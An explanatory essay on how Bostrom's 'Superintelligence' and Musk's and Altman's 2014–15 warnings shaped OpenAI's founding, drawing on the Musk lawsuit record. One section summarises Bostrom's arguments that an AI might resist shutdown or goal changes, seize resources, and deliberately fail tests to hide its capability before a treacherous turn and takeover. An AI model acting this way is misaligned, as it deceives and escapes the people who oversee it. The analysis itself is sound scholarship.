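# How the superintelligence warnings of 2014 and 2015 influenced the founding of OpenAI

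## What was founded in 2015, and what evidence is there of the founders' motives?

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory in San Francisco. Its founders hoped to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Two of them, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, had read *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about AI systems far more capable than any human in almost every field. Both had recently warned the public that such work might lead to systems of this kind, and that these might end humanity.

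### The founders and Google

Musk, who runs the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, was the richest and best known of the founders. Altman ran Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley firm that funds and advises start-ups, and first conceived the laboratory as a Y Combinator project. Greg Brockman, who had been chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, did much of the hiring. Ilya Sutskever left Google to lead the research. He was one of the leading scientists working on neural networks, the software that learns from examples and underlies nearly all current AI.

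The founders measured themselves against Google. It had a strong research group, Google Brain, and in 2014 it bought DeepMind, a London laboratory led by Demis Hassabis that had made AGI its stated goal. A large share of the people who could plausibly build AGI therefore worked for one company.

OpenAI started small. It had no shareholders and no product, and it paid researchers out of donations. Musk and Altman co-chaired the board. Musk gave about $38 million over the first years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*. In July 2017, Sutskever still counted only 55 staff. OpenAI did not add a for-profit arm until 2019, a year after Musk had left the board, and the founders ended up in court over that change.

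### Three motives that are easy to confuse

Fear of **loss of control** is the worry that an advanced AI will pursue aims its makers did not intend and that nobody will be able to stop it. Who builds the AI hardly matters to this fear, since a careful and well-meaning company can lose control too. Fear of **concentration of power** is the worry that an AI that works exactly as intended will obey its owner and so give one person or company power over everyone else. **Rivalry** is the wish to be first, or not to be beaten by a particular competitor, apart from any effect on safety.

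People with these motives would want different things. Someone worried only about loss of control has reason to want slower work, more safety research or government rules. It is not obvious why that person would want another laboratory, because competing laboratories may hurry and take less care (the race effect). Someone worried about concentration of power has a much more direct reason to want a second strong laboratory, which the founders called a counterweight, to keep Google from deciding alone how AI is used. Someone motivated by rivalry with Google also wants a second laboratory, but wants it to win, and would still want that even if Google offered perfect guarantees.

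Beliefs about the speed of AI progress make the founders' motives harder to judge. In a fast takeoff, AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence within days or months, too quickly for anyone else to catch up. A lab meant as a counterweight to Google would fail at that purpose if it were even slightly behind when the takeoff began. A founder who feared Google's power and expected a fast takeoff would therefore have tried to reach superintelligence first, which looks the same from the outside as rivalry.

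Most of what the founders wrote fits more than one motive. When Altman told Musk in May 2015 that it would be good for someone other than Google to build AI first, he could have had any of the three motives. The useful evidence comes from questions on which the motives would lead to different choices, such as what the founders were willing to give up and whom they would trust with control. Even clear evidence of motive would not show that the warnings caused the founding, since a founder who sincerely feared superintelligence might have started an AI laboratory without ever hearing them. The founders' emails cannot directly show what would have happened without the warnings.

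### How the private record came out

For eight years outsiders had to rely on the founders' public statements and interviews. Their private emails started to become public after Musk sued in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 February 2024, alleging, according to Local News Matters, that Altman had perverted the company's charitable mission. OpenAI responded within a week by publishing a handful of old emails. Musk withdrew that suit in June and filed a new one in federal court on 5 August (Law360, *Musk v. Altman et al*). In November 2024 his lawyers filed a much larger batch of emails as exhibits, the earliest from May 2015. On 13 December OpenAI (2024) published a second selection under the heading "Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit".

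Each side chose what to publish, and those choices affect what readers conclude about 2015. Musk needed emails in which the founders promised a charity, and OpenAI needed to show that he had wanted a company, preferably one under his control. OpenAI's December timeline therefore starts in November 2015, when Musk questioned the planned structure, and leaves out the May and June emails in which Altman first gave Musk his reasons for starting a laboratory. Those emails are probably the most important in the collection for understanding the founders' motives.

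OpenAI also quotes the emails selectively. Its summary quotes Musk as saying that the structure was less than optimal and that he preferred an ordinary company with a parallel non-profit. An ellipsis replaces the sentence in between, where he objected that combining salaries from the non-profit with Y Combinator stock would confuse people's incentives. OpenAI didn't hide that sentence, since the full email appears further down the same page, but anyone who reads only the summary will think Musk simply preferred a business, when his complaint was partly about pay. Several other emails in the release have whole passages blacked out.

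Court papers unsealed before the trial, in 2025 and early 2026, added sworn depositions and parts of Brockman's private journal. The journal drew enough attention that authors and newspapers suing OpenAI over copyright in New York demanded it too, as Law360 reported in February 2026. The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026, and jurors saw emails, diary entries and text messages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*.

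In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who presided over the federal case, refused Musk an injunction. In the order, which Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* describes, she wrote that the emails were "highly suggestive" but not sufficient on their own, and that whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust "remains a toss-up". She still considered the evidence unclear when she sent the case to trial in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. She was ruling on a legal question, whether Musk had attached binding terms to his money. Why the founders wanted a laboratory is a vaguer question, and there is little reason to expect the same documents to settle it more clearly.

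### Why the verdict settles nothing about motives

On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously sided with OpenAI, finding that Musk had sued too late. Fortune (2026) reported that they did not rule on the merits of his complaint. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language review of the court file, the verdict form began with the deadline, so once jurors found a claim late, they did not need to decide whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust or unjustly enriched itself. The jury was only advisory, and the judge adopted its finding as her own.

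International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* gives the cut-off as August 2021, November 2021 or August 2022, depending on the claim. Jurors had to decide whether any harm to Musk came before those dates, which they could do without judging what anyone had feared or wanted in 2015.

The claims closest to the founders' state of mind never reached the jury. Musk had accused Altman and Brockman of winning his donations with promises they did not mean, but he dropped these fraud claims on the eve of trial, as Mekelburg and Burnson (2026) reported in *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*. A verdict on them would at least have touched on the two men's sincerity. Even a full ruling on the remaining claims would not have established the founders' motives, because those claims concerned the terms of Musk's gifts, chiefly that OpenAI stay non-profit and share its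 technology openly, and two founders could have agreed to both terms for entirely different reasons.

Both sides have since made claims that the jury's verdict doesn't support. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said jurors had quickly seen the suit as an after-the-fact contrivance, but they weren't asked whether it was one. In posts quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* (2026), Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and wrote that nobody who had followed the case could doubt that Altman and Brockman stole a charity. He is right that the merits went undecided, but the verdict doesn't support his claim that they stole a charity.

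The trial was also a poor place to examine the fear of losing control of AI. Musk's lawyers wanted to question an expert witness about the risk of human extinction, and OpenAI objected. Gonzalez Rogers, who had made clear early on that she did not want a debate about AI's dangers, limited the expert's testimony. In doing so, she remarked on the irony that Musk was building a company in the same field despite those risks, according to Reuters' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026). Musk did testify about his own fears. But lawyers had far more reason to press witnesses on money and control of OpenAI, so the thin courtroom record on extinction is not evidence that the founders cared little about it in 2015.

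Musk said at once that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He could not simply do so, because parts of his case were still open and an appeal normally has to wait for a final judgment on everything. On 19 May he asked the judge to use Rule 54(b) of the federal procedure rules, which allows a separate final judgment on finished claims where there is "no just reason for delay". As of mid-August 2026, according to Mondaq, she had entered no such judgment and he had filed no notice of appeal. (Reports that summer of an appeal by xAI, the AI company Musk founded in 2023, concern a different lawsuit, about trade secrets.)

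The remaining claims are mostly about competition. Musk and xAI accuse OpenAI and Microsoft of breaking antitrust law, and OpenAI has counterclaims for harassment, as NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator* reported in July. The judge has appointed a mediator, R. David Proctor, for every claim without a final judgment, according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026). The whole dispute could therefore be settled before any court decides whether OpenAI abandoned its founding purpose.

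### How far to trust each kind of source

Memories offered in the lawsuit deserve the most suspicion. Musk repeatedly testified that OpenAI was a charity, the word his legal claim depended on, but Reuters noted that the word does not appear in the 2015 announcement. He also testified that he came up with the idea. In the earliest published email, Altman proposes it to Musk, though Musk may have suggested it to Altman in an earlier conversation. Musk had a financial reason to remember his own role as central. His damages expert traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to his donations, according to Schrager, who covered the trial for the *Daily Journal*, a legal newspaper. Musk asked for any award to go to OpenAI's non-profit arm, which weakens the financial motive. But he also had a competitive motive, since OpenAI competes with his own company and he wanted Altman and Brockman removed from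 it.

OpenAI's witnesses had as much at stake. If they had lost, Altman and Brockman could have been removed from their posts while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and their defence was easier if Musk had always wanted control. These interests don't prove that anyone lied, since people who have quarrelled for eight years can sincerely misremember how they started. Cross-examination exposes some of these errors, and testimony is more reliable where a witness concedes something awkward or both sides agree.

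The emails of 2015 are better evidence, because the founders wrote them before they fell out and before anyone knew what OpenAI would become. But Altman was asking for help from Musk, who was very rich, and he knew what Musk feared. When Altman stressed the dangers of AI and of Google, he may have been giving his own reasons, the reasons he expected to persuade Musk, or both. The emails' subject matter also skews the evidence, because founders who are trying to hire researchers away from Google will write about Google as a competitor, whatever their original motives were.

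The collection also has gaps. Musk replied to the first proposal that it was probably worth a conversation, but nobody has a record of that conversation. The emails published in 2024 then skip from late June to 20 November 2015, so the collection has almost nothing from the months when the plan took shape. Brockman's journal is useful in a different way, because he wasn't writing to persuade a reader, but it gives only one founder's view, and the public has seen only the excerpts that lawyers chose.

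Public writing from 2014 and 2015 has fixed dates and did not depend on litigation to be released, but people publish their more flattering reasons. Few founders would announce a laboratory by saying they wanted to beat Google, so the absence of rivalry from these founders' public statements is very weak evidence that it did not motivate them. The launch announcement needs particular care, because Musk told Altman three days beforehand that its whole point was to attract talent. The warnings are somewhat more reliable, since Musk and Altman issued them before they had a laboratory to staff. However, Altman published his in February and March 2015, less than three months before he proposed the project to Musk, and he may already have had it in mind.

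## What did the warnings of 2014 and 2015 say, and what did they recommend?

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) was the fullest statement of the danger that Musk and Altman warned about. Its argument was about what would follow if somebody built an AI far more capable than people. Bostrom thought it somewhat likely that such an AI would arrive this century, but he did not claim that it was close, and he wrote in the preface that many of his points were probably wrong.

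Few of the ideas in Bostrom's book were new. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good had described how a machine that designs better machines could set off an "intelligence explosion". In a review also titled *Superintelligence*, Ben Goertzel (2015) traced nearly all of the book's main ideas to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer who had been publishing online about advanced AI for about fifteen years. Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, restated these ideas in the careful style of academic philosophy, which made them much harder to dismiss as science fiction.

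### How a harmless goal could lead to catastrophe

The argument starts with what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. We therefore can't assume that a system will become kind as it becomes more intelligent. A superintelligence could in principle care only about calculating the digits of pi. That goal is much easier for programmers to specify than human welfare, so unless they make a special effort, the first superintelligence may well have a similarly simple and pointless goal.

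Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims help with nearly every final goal. He thinks this would make even a machine that calculates pi dangerous. The machine would have a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't calculate digits when it isn't running. It would also have reasons to stop anyone from changing its goal, to make itself smarter, to invent better technology and to acquire more matter and energy, because all of these would give it more digits in the end. People might get in its way, and their bodies contain atoms it could use, so it could drive humanity extinct without being hostile to people.

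He adds, however, that an agent without advanced technology, or one that faces equally strong competitors, may lose more than it gains by grabbing resources. The danger therefore comes mainly from a system that is much stronger than everything around it.

Writing down a better goal is harder than it looks. An AI whose goal was to make people smile might paralyse their facial muscles into a permanent grin. If its goal were to make them happy, it might put electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. Such an AI might understand that its programmers meant something else, but it would still pursue the goal they wrote.

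Bostrom argues that testing may not catch such mistakes. Developers could keep an AI in an isolated environment and release it only if it behaved well, but a hostile AI would also have reason to behave well in order to be released. A clever enough system would cooperate, might deliberately fail some tests to hide how capable it had become, and would act on its real goal only once nobody could stop it. He calls this the treacherous turn. He imagines years in which self-driving cars and military robots have fewer accidents as they get smarter, and everyone concludes from solid data that smarter AI is safer. This is true of weak systems but stops being true, without warning, once a system is strong enough.

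If this is right, developers get only one attempt. They need to work out how to make a superintelligence do what they intend, which Bostrom calls the control problem, before they have one to experiment on.

Goertzel, who builds AGI software, accepted that these arguments have some logical foundation. But he thought that people who made them often showed only that a terrible outcome was possible, then talked as if it were likely. He also objected that they treat AI as a reward maximiser, which is only one way of designing it. His complaint about likelihood has some force, because the orthogonality thesis shows only that intelligence does not guarantee good goals. Bostrom's case that catastrophe is probable also relies on simple goals being easier to build than humane ones, an engineering claim that nobody could test in 2014.

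### Why it matters who gets there first

Whether one project gets far ahead of its competitors depends partly on the speed of the takeoff. Bostrom counts a takeoff as fast if it lasts hours, days or weeks, and as slow if it lasts many years or decades. To judge how far ahead the leading project might be, he looked at six technologies over which the great powers had competed, including the atomic bomb, satellite launchers and human spaceflight. The gap between the leader and the next country ranged from about one month to about 60 months. With gaps like these, the leader would probably complete a fast takeoff before anyone else had started one, whereas in a slow takeoff several projects would probably advance together.

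Takeoffs of medium length are harder to judge. Bostrom gives an example in which one project could dominate even though its nearest rival starts before it finishes. Suppose the climb from human level to superintelligence takes a year, and the leading project starts six months ahead. Progress is slow for the first nine months, after which the AI makes most of the improvements to itself and covers the remaining distance in three. The leader then reaches superintelligence in month twelve, three months before its rival reaches the stage of rapid self-improvement.

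A project that far ahead would have what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough for complete world domination. It could then shut down its competitors and create a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. That decision-maker would be the AI itself if the developers had failed to solve the control problem (loss of control), and otherwise whoever directed the project (concentration of power). Bostrom notes that the American electorate, about a tenth of the world's adults, ultimately directed the atomic bomb project, but he cannot rule out that a small team or even a lone hacker would direct a superintelligence project.

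The book therefore contains both warnings, but Bostrom does not give them equal weight. He devotes several chapters to control and is fairly relaxed about a singleton in itself, which could be a democracy as easily as a tyranny. He even doubts there would be a good moral objection to making a temporary lead permanent if the leader used it to set up a fair and representative world government. And if nobody solves the control problem, he writes, the amount of collaboration after the takeoff may scarcely matter. A reader who came away worried mainly about Google's power would have had quite a different emphasis from Bostrom's.

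Bostrom also considered whether several AIs of similar strength might keep one another in check, which is close to the founders' later idea of a counterweight. He was doubtful because, unless the takeoff is slow, the projects building the AIs might have to synchronise their progress deliberately to stop one from pulling ahead. Even a stable balance would leave some power with AIs whose goals nobody had really chosen.

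### How a race reduces care

In Bostrom's sense, a race can exist with only one project, as long as that project fears being overtaken. For example, the Allies hurried to build the atomic bomb because they wrongly believed that Germany was close to having one.

He uses a simple model to show how such fear reduces safety. Several teams compete to build the first superintelligence. Each team's performance equals its capability, meaning its ability and luck, minus a penalty for its safety precautions. The highest-performing team wins, and the fewer precautions it took, the more dangerous its AI is. If all the teams are equally capable, the one that takes the fewest precautions wins, so each has a reason to take slightly fewer than the others, until none takes any. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

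The result is less extreme when teams differ in capability, because cutting a few precautions is then less likely to change who wins. Teams also take more care when they have a stake in one another's success, since losing is then less bad for them. Surprisingly, the risk in the model rises when teams know who is ahead. A team that knows it is leading can be more careful, but teams that learn they are behind or nearly tied cut precautions, and that increases the risk by more than the leader's care reduces it. More competitors also increase the risk. With five teams instead of two, each has a smaller chance of winning and so more reason to cut precautions.

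That last result complicates the case for starting another laboratory for the sake of safety, because in the model a careful newcomer helps only if it is capable enough to win despite its precautions.

Early readers noticed that the model is crude. *Superintelligence 28*, a 2015 post for an online reading group on the book, includes objections from Miles Brundage, who doubted that safety and capability compete so directly. Customers may reward careful companies, many AI researchers may care about safety for its own sake, and an AI that works closely with people may need to be safe to be useful. The post also points out a problem with the equilibrium, which is that a team that spends nothing on safety is competing for a world that its own AI will then ruin. Most teams would accept a lower chance of winning in return for a better prize, so many versions of the model predict too little safety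 rather than none. This weakens Bostrom's conclusion but doesn't reverse it, because competing teams would still take less care than if they could agree on a common standard.

### What Bostrom recommended

Bostrom's answer to the race was collaboration, which he expected to reduce haste, leave more money for safety, let projects share ideas about control and spread the benefits more widely. Small teams could pool their efforts, companies could merge or invest in one another, and states could run a joint project. This project would need extreme secrecy, perhaps with its scientists physically isolated, and he thought such security might be nearly unattainable at the time. He also worried that formal collaboration might speed up AI development.

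For the time being, Bostrom proposed only a moral norm. Under his "common good principle", people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. A company could adopt the principle by promising to share with everyone any profits above some enormous threshold, such as a trillion dollars a year. The promise would cost almost nothing, since hardly any company expects to earn that much. Bostrom admitted that professing good intentions does not make a dangerous technology safe, but he hoped that an early commitment would have time to become established.

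In his final chapter he recommended things people could do straight away. He wanted more research into strategy, because on many questions nobody knew whether a given change would help or do harm. He wanted a community of careful researchers and well-informed donors who could act as they learned more. He also recommended technical work on safety, as well as better practices among AI researchers, and he cautioned them against solving problems that would bring AI closer without helping as much to control it. For the same reason he thought that faster progress in computer hardware was, on balance, undesirable.

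Bostrom conceded that superintelligence could remove other threats to humanity, and that people alive today have a selfish reason to want it soon, since nearly all of them will otherwise be dead within a century. He did not argue that it should never be built. He told AI researchers at the Royal Society in London that it would be tragic if machine intelligence never reached its full capacity, according to *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile of him (Khatchadourian, 2015).

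In *A Difficult Topic*, a short essay for the website Edge, Bostrom (2015) wrote that the most useful step at that stage was to expand the tiny field working on the control problem. He wanted to recruit mathematicians, theoretical computer scientists and perhaps philosophers, so that they would already be in place when the nature of the problem became clearer.

### How the warning spread

*Superintelligence* became a bestseller despite being a dense book. Musk recommended it on Twitter, and Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, also recommended it. Khatchadourian reports that Gates, in a talk in China, said of people who saw no problem, "How can they not see what a huge challenge this is?"

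Stephen Hawking, then probably the most famous living scientist, brought the subject to a far larger audience. In 2014 he wrote an article about it with Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, and he repeated the warning in a BBC interview. When Goertzel told people that he was building AGI, they began to ask whether Hawking wasn't worried that a truly smart machine would kill everybody, whoever built it. The public version of the warning was mostly about loss of control, and it largely left out the question of who would build AGI first.

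Several of these people had discussed the subject with Bostrom before his book appeared. He thanks Russell, Tegmark and Musk in the acknowledgements, along with Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence for his argument than if they had all reached it independently. These discussions also meant that the argument reached people who were building AI, or would soon fund its development, before the book was published.

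AI researchers took longer to persuade. Some years earlier Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft scientist, had brought a group of them to Asilomar in California to discuss the long-term effects of their work, and most had doubted that an intelligence explosion was a serious prospect. Bart Selman, who co-organised the panel, told Khatchadourian that the mood was "it's all academic". Progress in deep learning, which uses neural networks to find patterns in large amounts of data, then changed many minds. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT predicted that it would take at least another twenty years of basic research before computers could describe the content of images. A month later Google announced a system that wrote captions for photographs, although Poggio denied that it understood the images.

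In January 2015 Tegmark hosted a closed meeting in Puerto Rico for the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with threats to humanity's survival. AI researchers, legal scholars and people already working on AI safety attended. The meeting led to an open letter, signed by many prominent researchers, which called for more research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Signing it committed them to little and did not mean they endorsed Bostrom's whole argument. Khatchadourian found that most researchers who had become interested in the dangers were still busy with nearer-term problems such as privacy, unemployment and weapons.

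Musk then pledged $10 million in grants for academics who wanted to study AI safety. Bostrom's institute helped assess the applications and later received $1.5 million from Musk for a policy unit. This was very close to what Bostrom had recommended, although Musk went on to give OpenAI almost four times as much as he had pledged in grants.

### The researchers who thought the alarm premature

Many leading figures in AI thought the warnings were a distraction, and Khatchadourian collected their reactions. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, called the fear a "Frankenstein complex". Another researcher compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford said that AI was "eons away", and Jaron Lanier, a researcher at Microsoft, thought the debate was religion in technical language.

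Apart from Lanier's, these objections are mostly about timing. Etzioni agreed that the field would eventually have to face Bostrom's questions, but said that nobody responsible expected anything like true AI within five to ten years. Bostrom could accept that, since he had not predicted an early arrival either. In his poll of AI researchers, the median answer gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2050. Russell replied that nobody can predict when a breakthrough will come. He liked to tell colleagues how the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933, and how Leo Szilard read the remark the next day and thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

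Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who worked at Google, did not expect AI before 2070, but he was gloomier about it than many of the people raising the alarm. He told Bostrom that political systems would use AI to terrorise people, and told Khatchadourian that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. Someone who shared his fears and his timeline would have had little reason to rush to found a laboratory in 2015.

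### Did the warnings advise founding a rival laboratory?

Bostrom called for better strategy, more cooperation and research on control, and the Puerto Rico letter also called for research. Bostrom did not recommend founding a laboratory to compete with existing ones. Goertzel thought Bostrom's book pointed the opposite way, towards heavy regulation and perhaps a small group of government-approved researchers.

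Bostrom did describe one argument that a technology's danger is a reason to start building it, which he found in Eric Drexler's writing on molecular nanotechnology. According to this argument, people will take a dangerous technology seriously enough to prepare properly only once a large effort to build it is under way. An effort that starts early begins with more primitive tools and so takes longer to succeed, which leaves more time to prepare. The builders should therefore start at once. Bostrom said explicitly that he was not endorsing this argument. He presented it as an attempt to manipulate the public into a sensible response, and he thought there might be a moral case for avoiding such tactics. In any case, the argument is about getting society to take the danger seriously, and it would apply even if there were no rival to beat.

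Still, a would-be founder could find encouragement in the book. Bostrom thought there was almost no chance that everyone would refrain from building superintelligence. He compared humanity to a crowd of children, each with a trigger for the same bomb, and expected that "some little idiot" would press one. He argued that the first project to succeed might decide the future for everyone else, and he allowed that a small project run by an altruist could, in principle, share the benefits fairly. A reader who accepted all this could easily conclude that a well-meaning team should try to build superintelligence first. Bostrom did not draw that conclusion, and in his model of the race each additional competitor increased the danger.

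## How did the warnings reach Musk and Altman?

Musk heard about the danger from the head of DeepMind about two years before *Superintelligence* came out, so the book supported a fear he already had. Altman published his own warning in early 2015, after reading the book and after Musk had made the subject famous. The journalist Karen Hao thinks Altman wrote it partly to win Musk over.

### Musk was worried before he recommended the book

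Musk met Demis Hassabis in 2012, and Hassabis soon visited him at the SpaceX factory in California. Hao (2025), in *Book excerpt*, from her history of OpenAI, *Empire of AI*, describes their conversation in the canteen. Hassabis suggested that AI more intelligent than people could threaten humanity. Musk had thought of a Mars colony as a refuge if things went wrong on Earth, but Hassabis, amused, told him that a superintelligence would follow people there. Musk then invested $5 million in DeepMind to keep watch on it. In 2013 he quarrelled about the danger with his friend Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, and according to Hao he talked about it incessantly from then on.

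Accounts of private conversations depend on people's memories, but Musk said something similar in public at the time. In June 2014, about two months before he recommended Bostrom's book, he told CNBC that he had invested in DeepMind and another AI company, Vicarious, mainly to "keep an eye on what's going on with artificial intelligence". He saw "potentially a dangerous outcome there", according to the transcript in *Elon Musk interested in AI safety*. He also pointed out that the scientists in *The Terminator* had not expected to build a killing machine.

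The published book therefore did not start Musk's fear. Bostrom's ideas may have contributed to it before the book came out, because he had been writing papers about superintelligence for years and thanked both Musk and Hassabis in the book's acknowledgements. It isn't clear how much of what Hassabis told Musk in 2012 came from Bostrom, from Yudkowsky or from Hassabis's own thinking.

### What Musk said in 2014

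Musk recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter at the start of August 2014, adding: "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes." The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018) reproduces the post with a time of 10.33 p.m. on 2 August, while Pasick's *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (2014) dates it to 3 August, probably because of a difference in time zones. In a second post, Musk hoped that "we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but thought it increasingly probable that we are. A boot loader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.

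*What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (Newcomb, 2014) reported on 4 August that Musk had written this after reading the book. The book did not go on sale in the United States until September, so he presumably had an early or British copy.

That autumn Musk gave an example very like Bostrom's machine that calculates pi. According to Business Insider's *ELON MUSK*, he told a Vanity Fair conference that an AI designed to get rid of spam might decide the best way to do so was to get rid of humans. When the interviewer asked whether people could escape on his rockets, Musk thought the apocalypse would more likely than not follow them from Earth. Hassabis had reportedly told him the same thing two years before. Musk seems to have drawn on both men, although he could have thought of either point himself.

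Musk gave his most famous warning on 24 October 2014, at a symposium for the centenary of the aeronautics department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, reports that Musk said AI could be the "biggest existential threat" and that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon". He compared AI developers to the man in horror stories who is sure he can control the demon with a pentagram and holy water, but fails. He also called for international regulation of the technology.

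In mid-November Musk commented on an essay by Jaron Lanier on the website Edge. He wrote that progress towards general AI was "incredibly fast", and that people without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind had no idea how fast. He put the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" within five years, or ten at most. He said the leading companies recognised the danger and had taken great steps to ensure safety, but that it was not yet clear whether they could control digital superintelligences and stop bad ones from escaping onto the internet.

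The comment disappeared within minutes. In *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, an online discussion that preserves the text, some readers suspected a hoax, partly because the forecast seemed too overconfident for Musk. His spokespeople then confirmed to reporters that the comment was genuine, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years*. SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI* explains that Musk had meant the comment to be private and that Edge published it through a misunderstanding. SlashGear's copy has "artificial general intelligence" where others have only "artificial intelligence", but the meaning is the same because Musk added in brackets that he did not mean narrow AI.

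If the comment was private, it is better evidence of Musk's beliefs than his speeches are, because he was not trying to alarm the public. He apparently expected serious danger within a decade. He attributed that timescale to having seen what DeepMind was doing. It did not come from Bostrom, who had not claimed that superintelligence was close.

MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014) described Musk's and Hawking's comments as apparently "heavily informed by *Superintelligence*". Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to work on the control problem, so it had some reason to be pleased about the book's influence. MIRI's guess fits Musk's recommendation of the book and his spam example, but fits his forecast much less well.

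Nearly everything Musk said in these remarks was about loss of control. He did not complain that Google or anyone else might gain too much power, even though Google had bought DeepMind in January. He may already have worried about that in private, but Altman and the rest of the public did not hear it from him that year.

### Why Altman thought it the greatest threat

Altman made his case in two posts on his personal blog. He published the first in the last week of February 2015 and the second about a week later, though he had promised it for the next day. VentureBeat's *Why Y Combinator’s Sam Altman thinks AI needs regulation* covered the second post on the day it appeared and placed the first in the week before. Dataconomy's *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon*, dated 6 March 2015, placed the second post in that week.

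Altman had intended to write only about what to do about machine intelligence. After showing drafts to a few people, he realised that he first had to explain why anyone should be afraid of it, and he did so in *Machine intelligence, part 1*. He used the term "superhuman machine intelligence", or SMI, because he thought the word "artificial" made it sound unreal or not very good. He meant roughly what Bostrom meant by superintelligence.

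Altman called the development of superhuman machine intelligence (SMI) "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought some other threats were more certain to happen, such as an engineered virus with a long incubation period and a high death rate. But a virus would probably leave some people alive, whereas SMI could kill every human in the universe. He added that people already feared most of the other threats, which suggests he thought SMI was neglected.

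Altman made several of the same arguments as Bostrom. He put the orthogonality and instrumental convergence arguments into everyday language, writing that a superhuman machine intelligence (SMI) would not have to be evil to wipe people out, since most goals could make use of resources that people currently use. He compared this to washing our hands, which we do without any ill will towards bacteria.

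Altman also repeated the argument that a machine may satisfy its instructions in a way nobody intended. Developers usually give a program a "fitness function", a measure of success that it tries to maximise. As a student in Stanford University's AI laboratory, Altman had learned that programs often find unpredicted ways to do so. He expected that someone would eventually give a program the goal of surviving and reproducing, and thought that doing both would help a program reach many other goals anyway.

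Like Bostrom, Altman thought that if software could improve itself, progress might look slow and then "all of a sudden go vertical". But he allowed that the change might be so gradual that people would barely notice it. He found it hard to have a strong opinion about whether superhuman machine intelligence was ten or a hundred years away.

Altman called *Superintelligence* an "excellent book" and "the best thing I've seen on this topic". His arguments also match the book's, which is stronger evidence of its influence than his praise. He left out Bostrom's model of how a race between developers makes them less careful, the part of the book most awkward for anyone thinking of starting another laboratory.

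Other parts of the post went beyond summarizing Bostrom. Altman treated the danger as the next stage of evolution, in which humans might disappear once they were no longer the fittest species. He admitted this was "in some sense" the system working as designed, but as a human he felt we should fight it. He suggested that intelligent species might always build machines that destroy them, which would help explain why we have seen no sign of aliens. He also argued that human intelligence might emerge from a few simple algorithms running on a lot of computing power. If so, researchers could be "one algorithm away" from matching it, or completely off track.

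That last argument is about whether AGI is feasible, and it would interest someone who wanted to build it as much as someone who feared it. He ended the post by calling it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to accept that SMI would be dangerous but assume that it would never arrive or was far off.

### The rules Altman proposed

Altman, in *Machine intelligence, part 2*, asked the American government, and all others, to regulate the development of SMI. He generally thought that governments regulated technology too much, but he made an exception where humanity's survival was at stake. He wanted a new agency, because he thought the American government had lost the trust of technology companies. He made five proposals:

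1. Regulators should monitor progress. They should look anywhere in the world for groups that seem to be training an SMI or already using one, and companies should show them from time to time what their systems can do. Companies could keep their methods secret.
2. Developers should take precautions against accidents. Beyond a certain stage, they might have to work only on computers with no network connection, have a person approve each round of self-improvement, and let outsiders review parts of the code.
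3. The first SMI should have three operating rules. It must not harm humanity, directly or indirectly. It should detect any other SMI under development but take no further action against it. Apart from that detection, it should have no effect on the world.
4. Groups that follow the rules should receive plenty of research funding, especially if they work on safety.
5. Governments should develop a longer-term plan for living safely and happily with SMI. Altman thought the most optimistic version was some kind of merger of humans and machines, but he saw no need to settle this yet.

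Altman worried that people might misuse machine intelligence, for instance to cause havoc in financial markets or air traffic control, and that developers might build a superhuman machine intelligence that acted unpredictably. He expected the first serious dangers to come from humans and machines working together.

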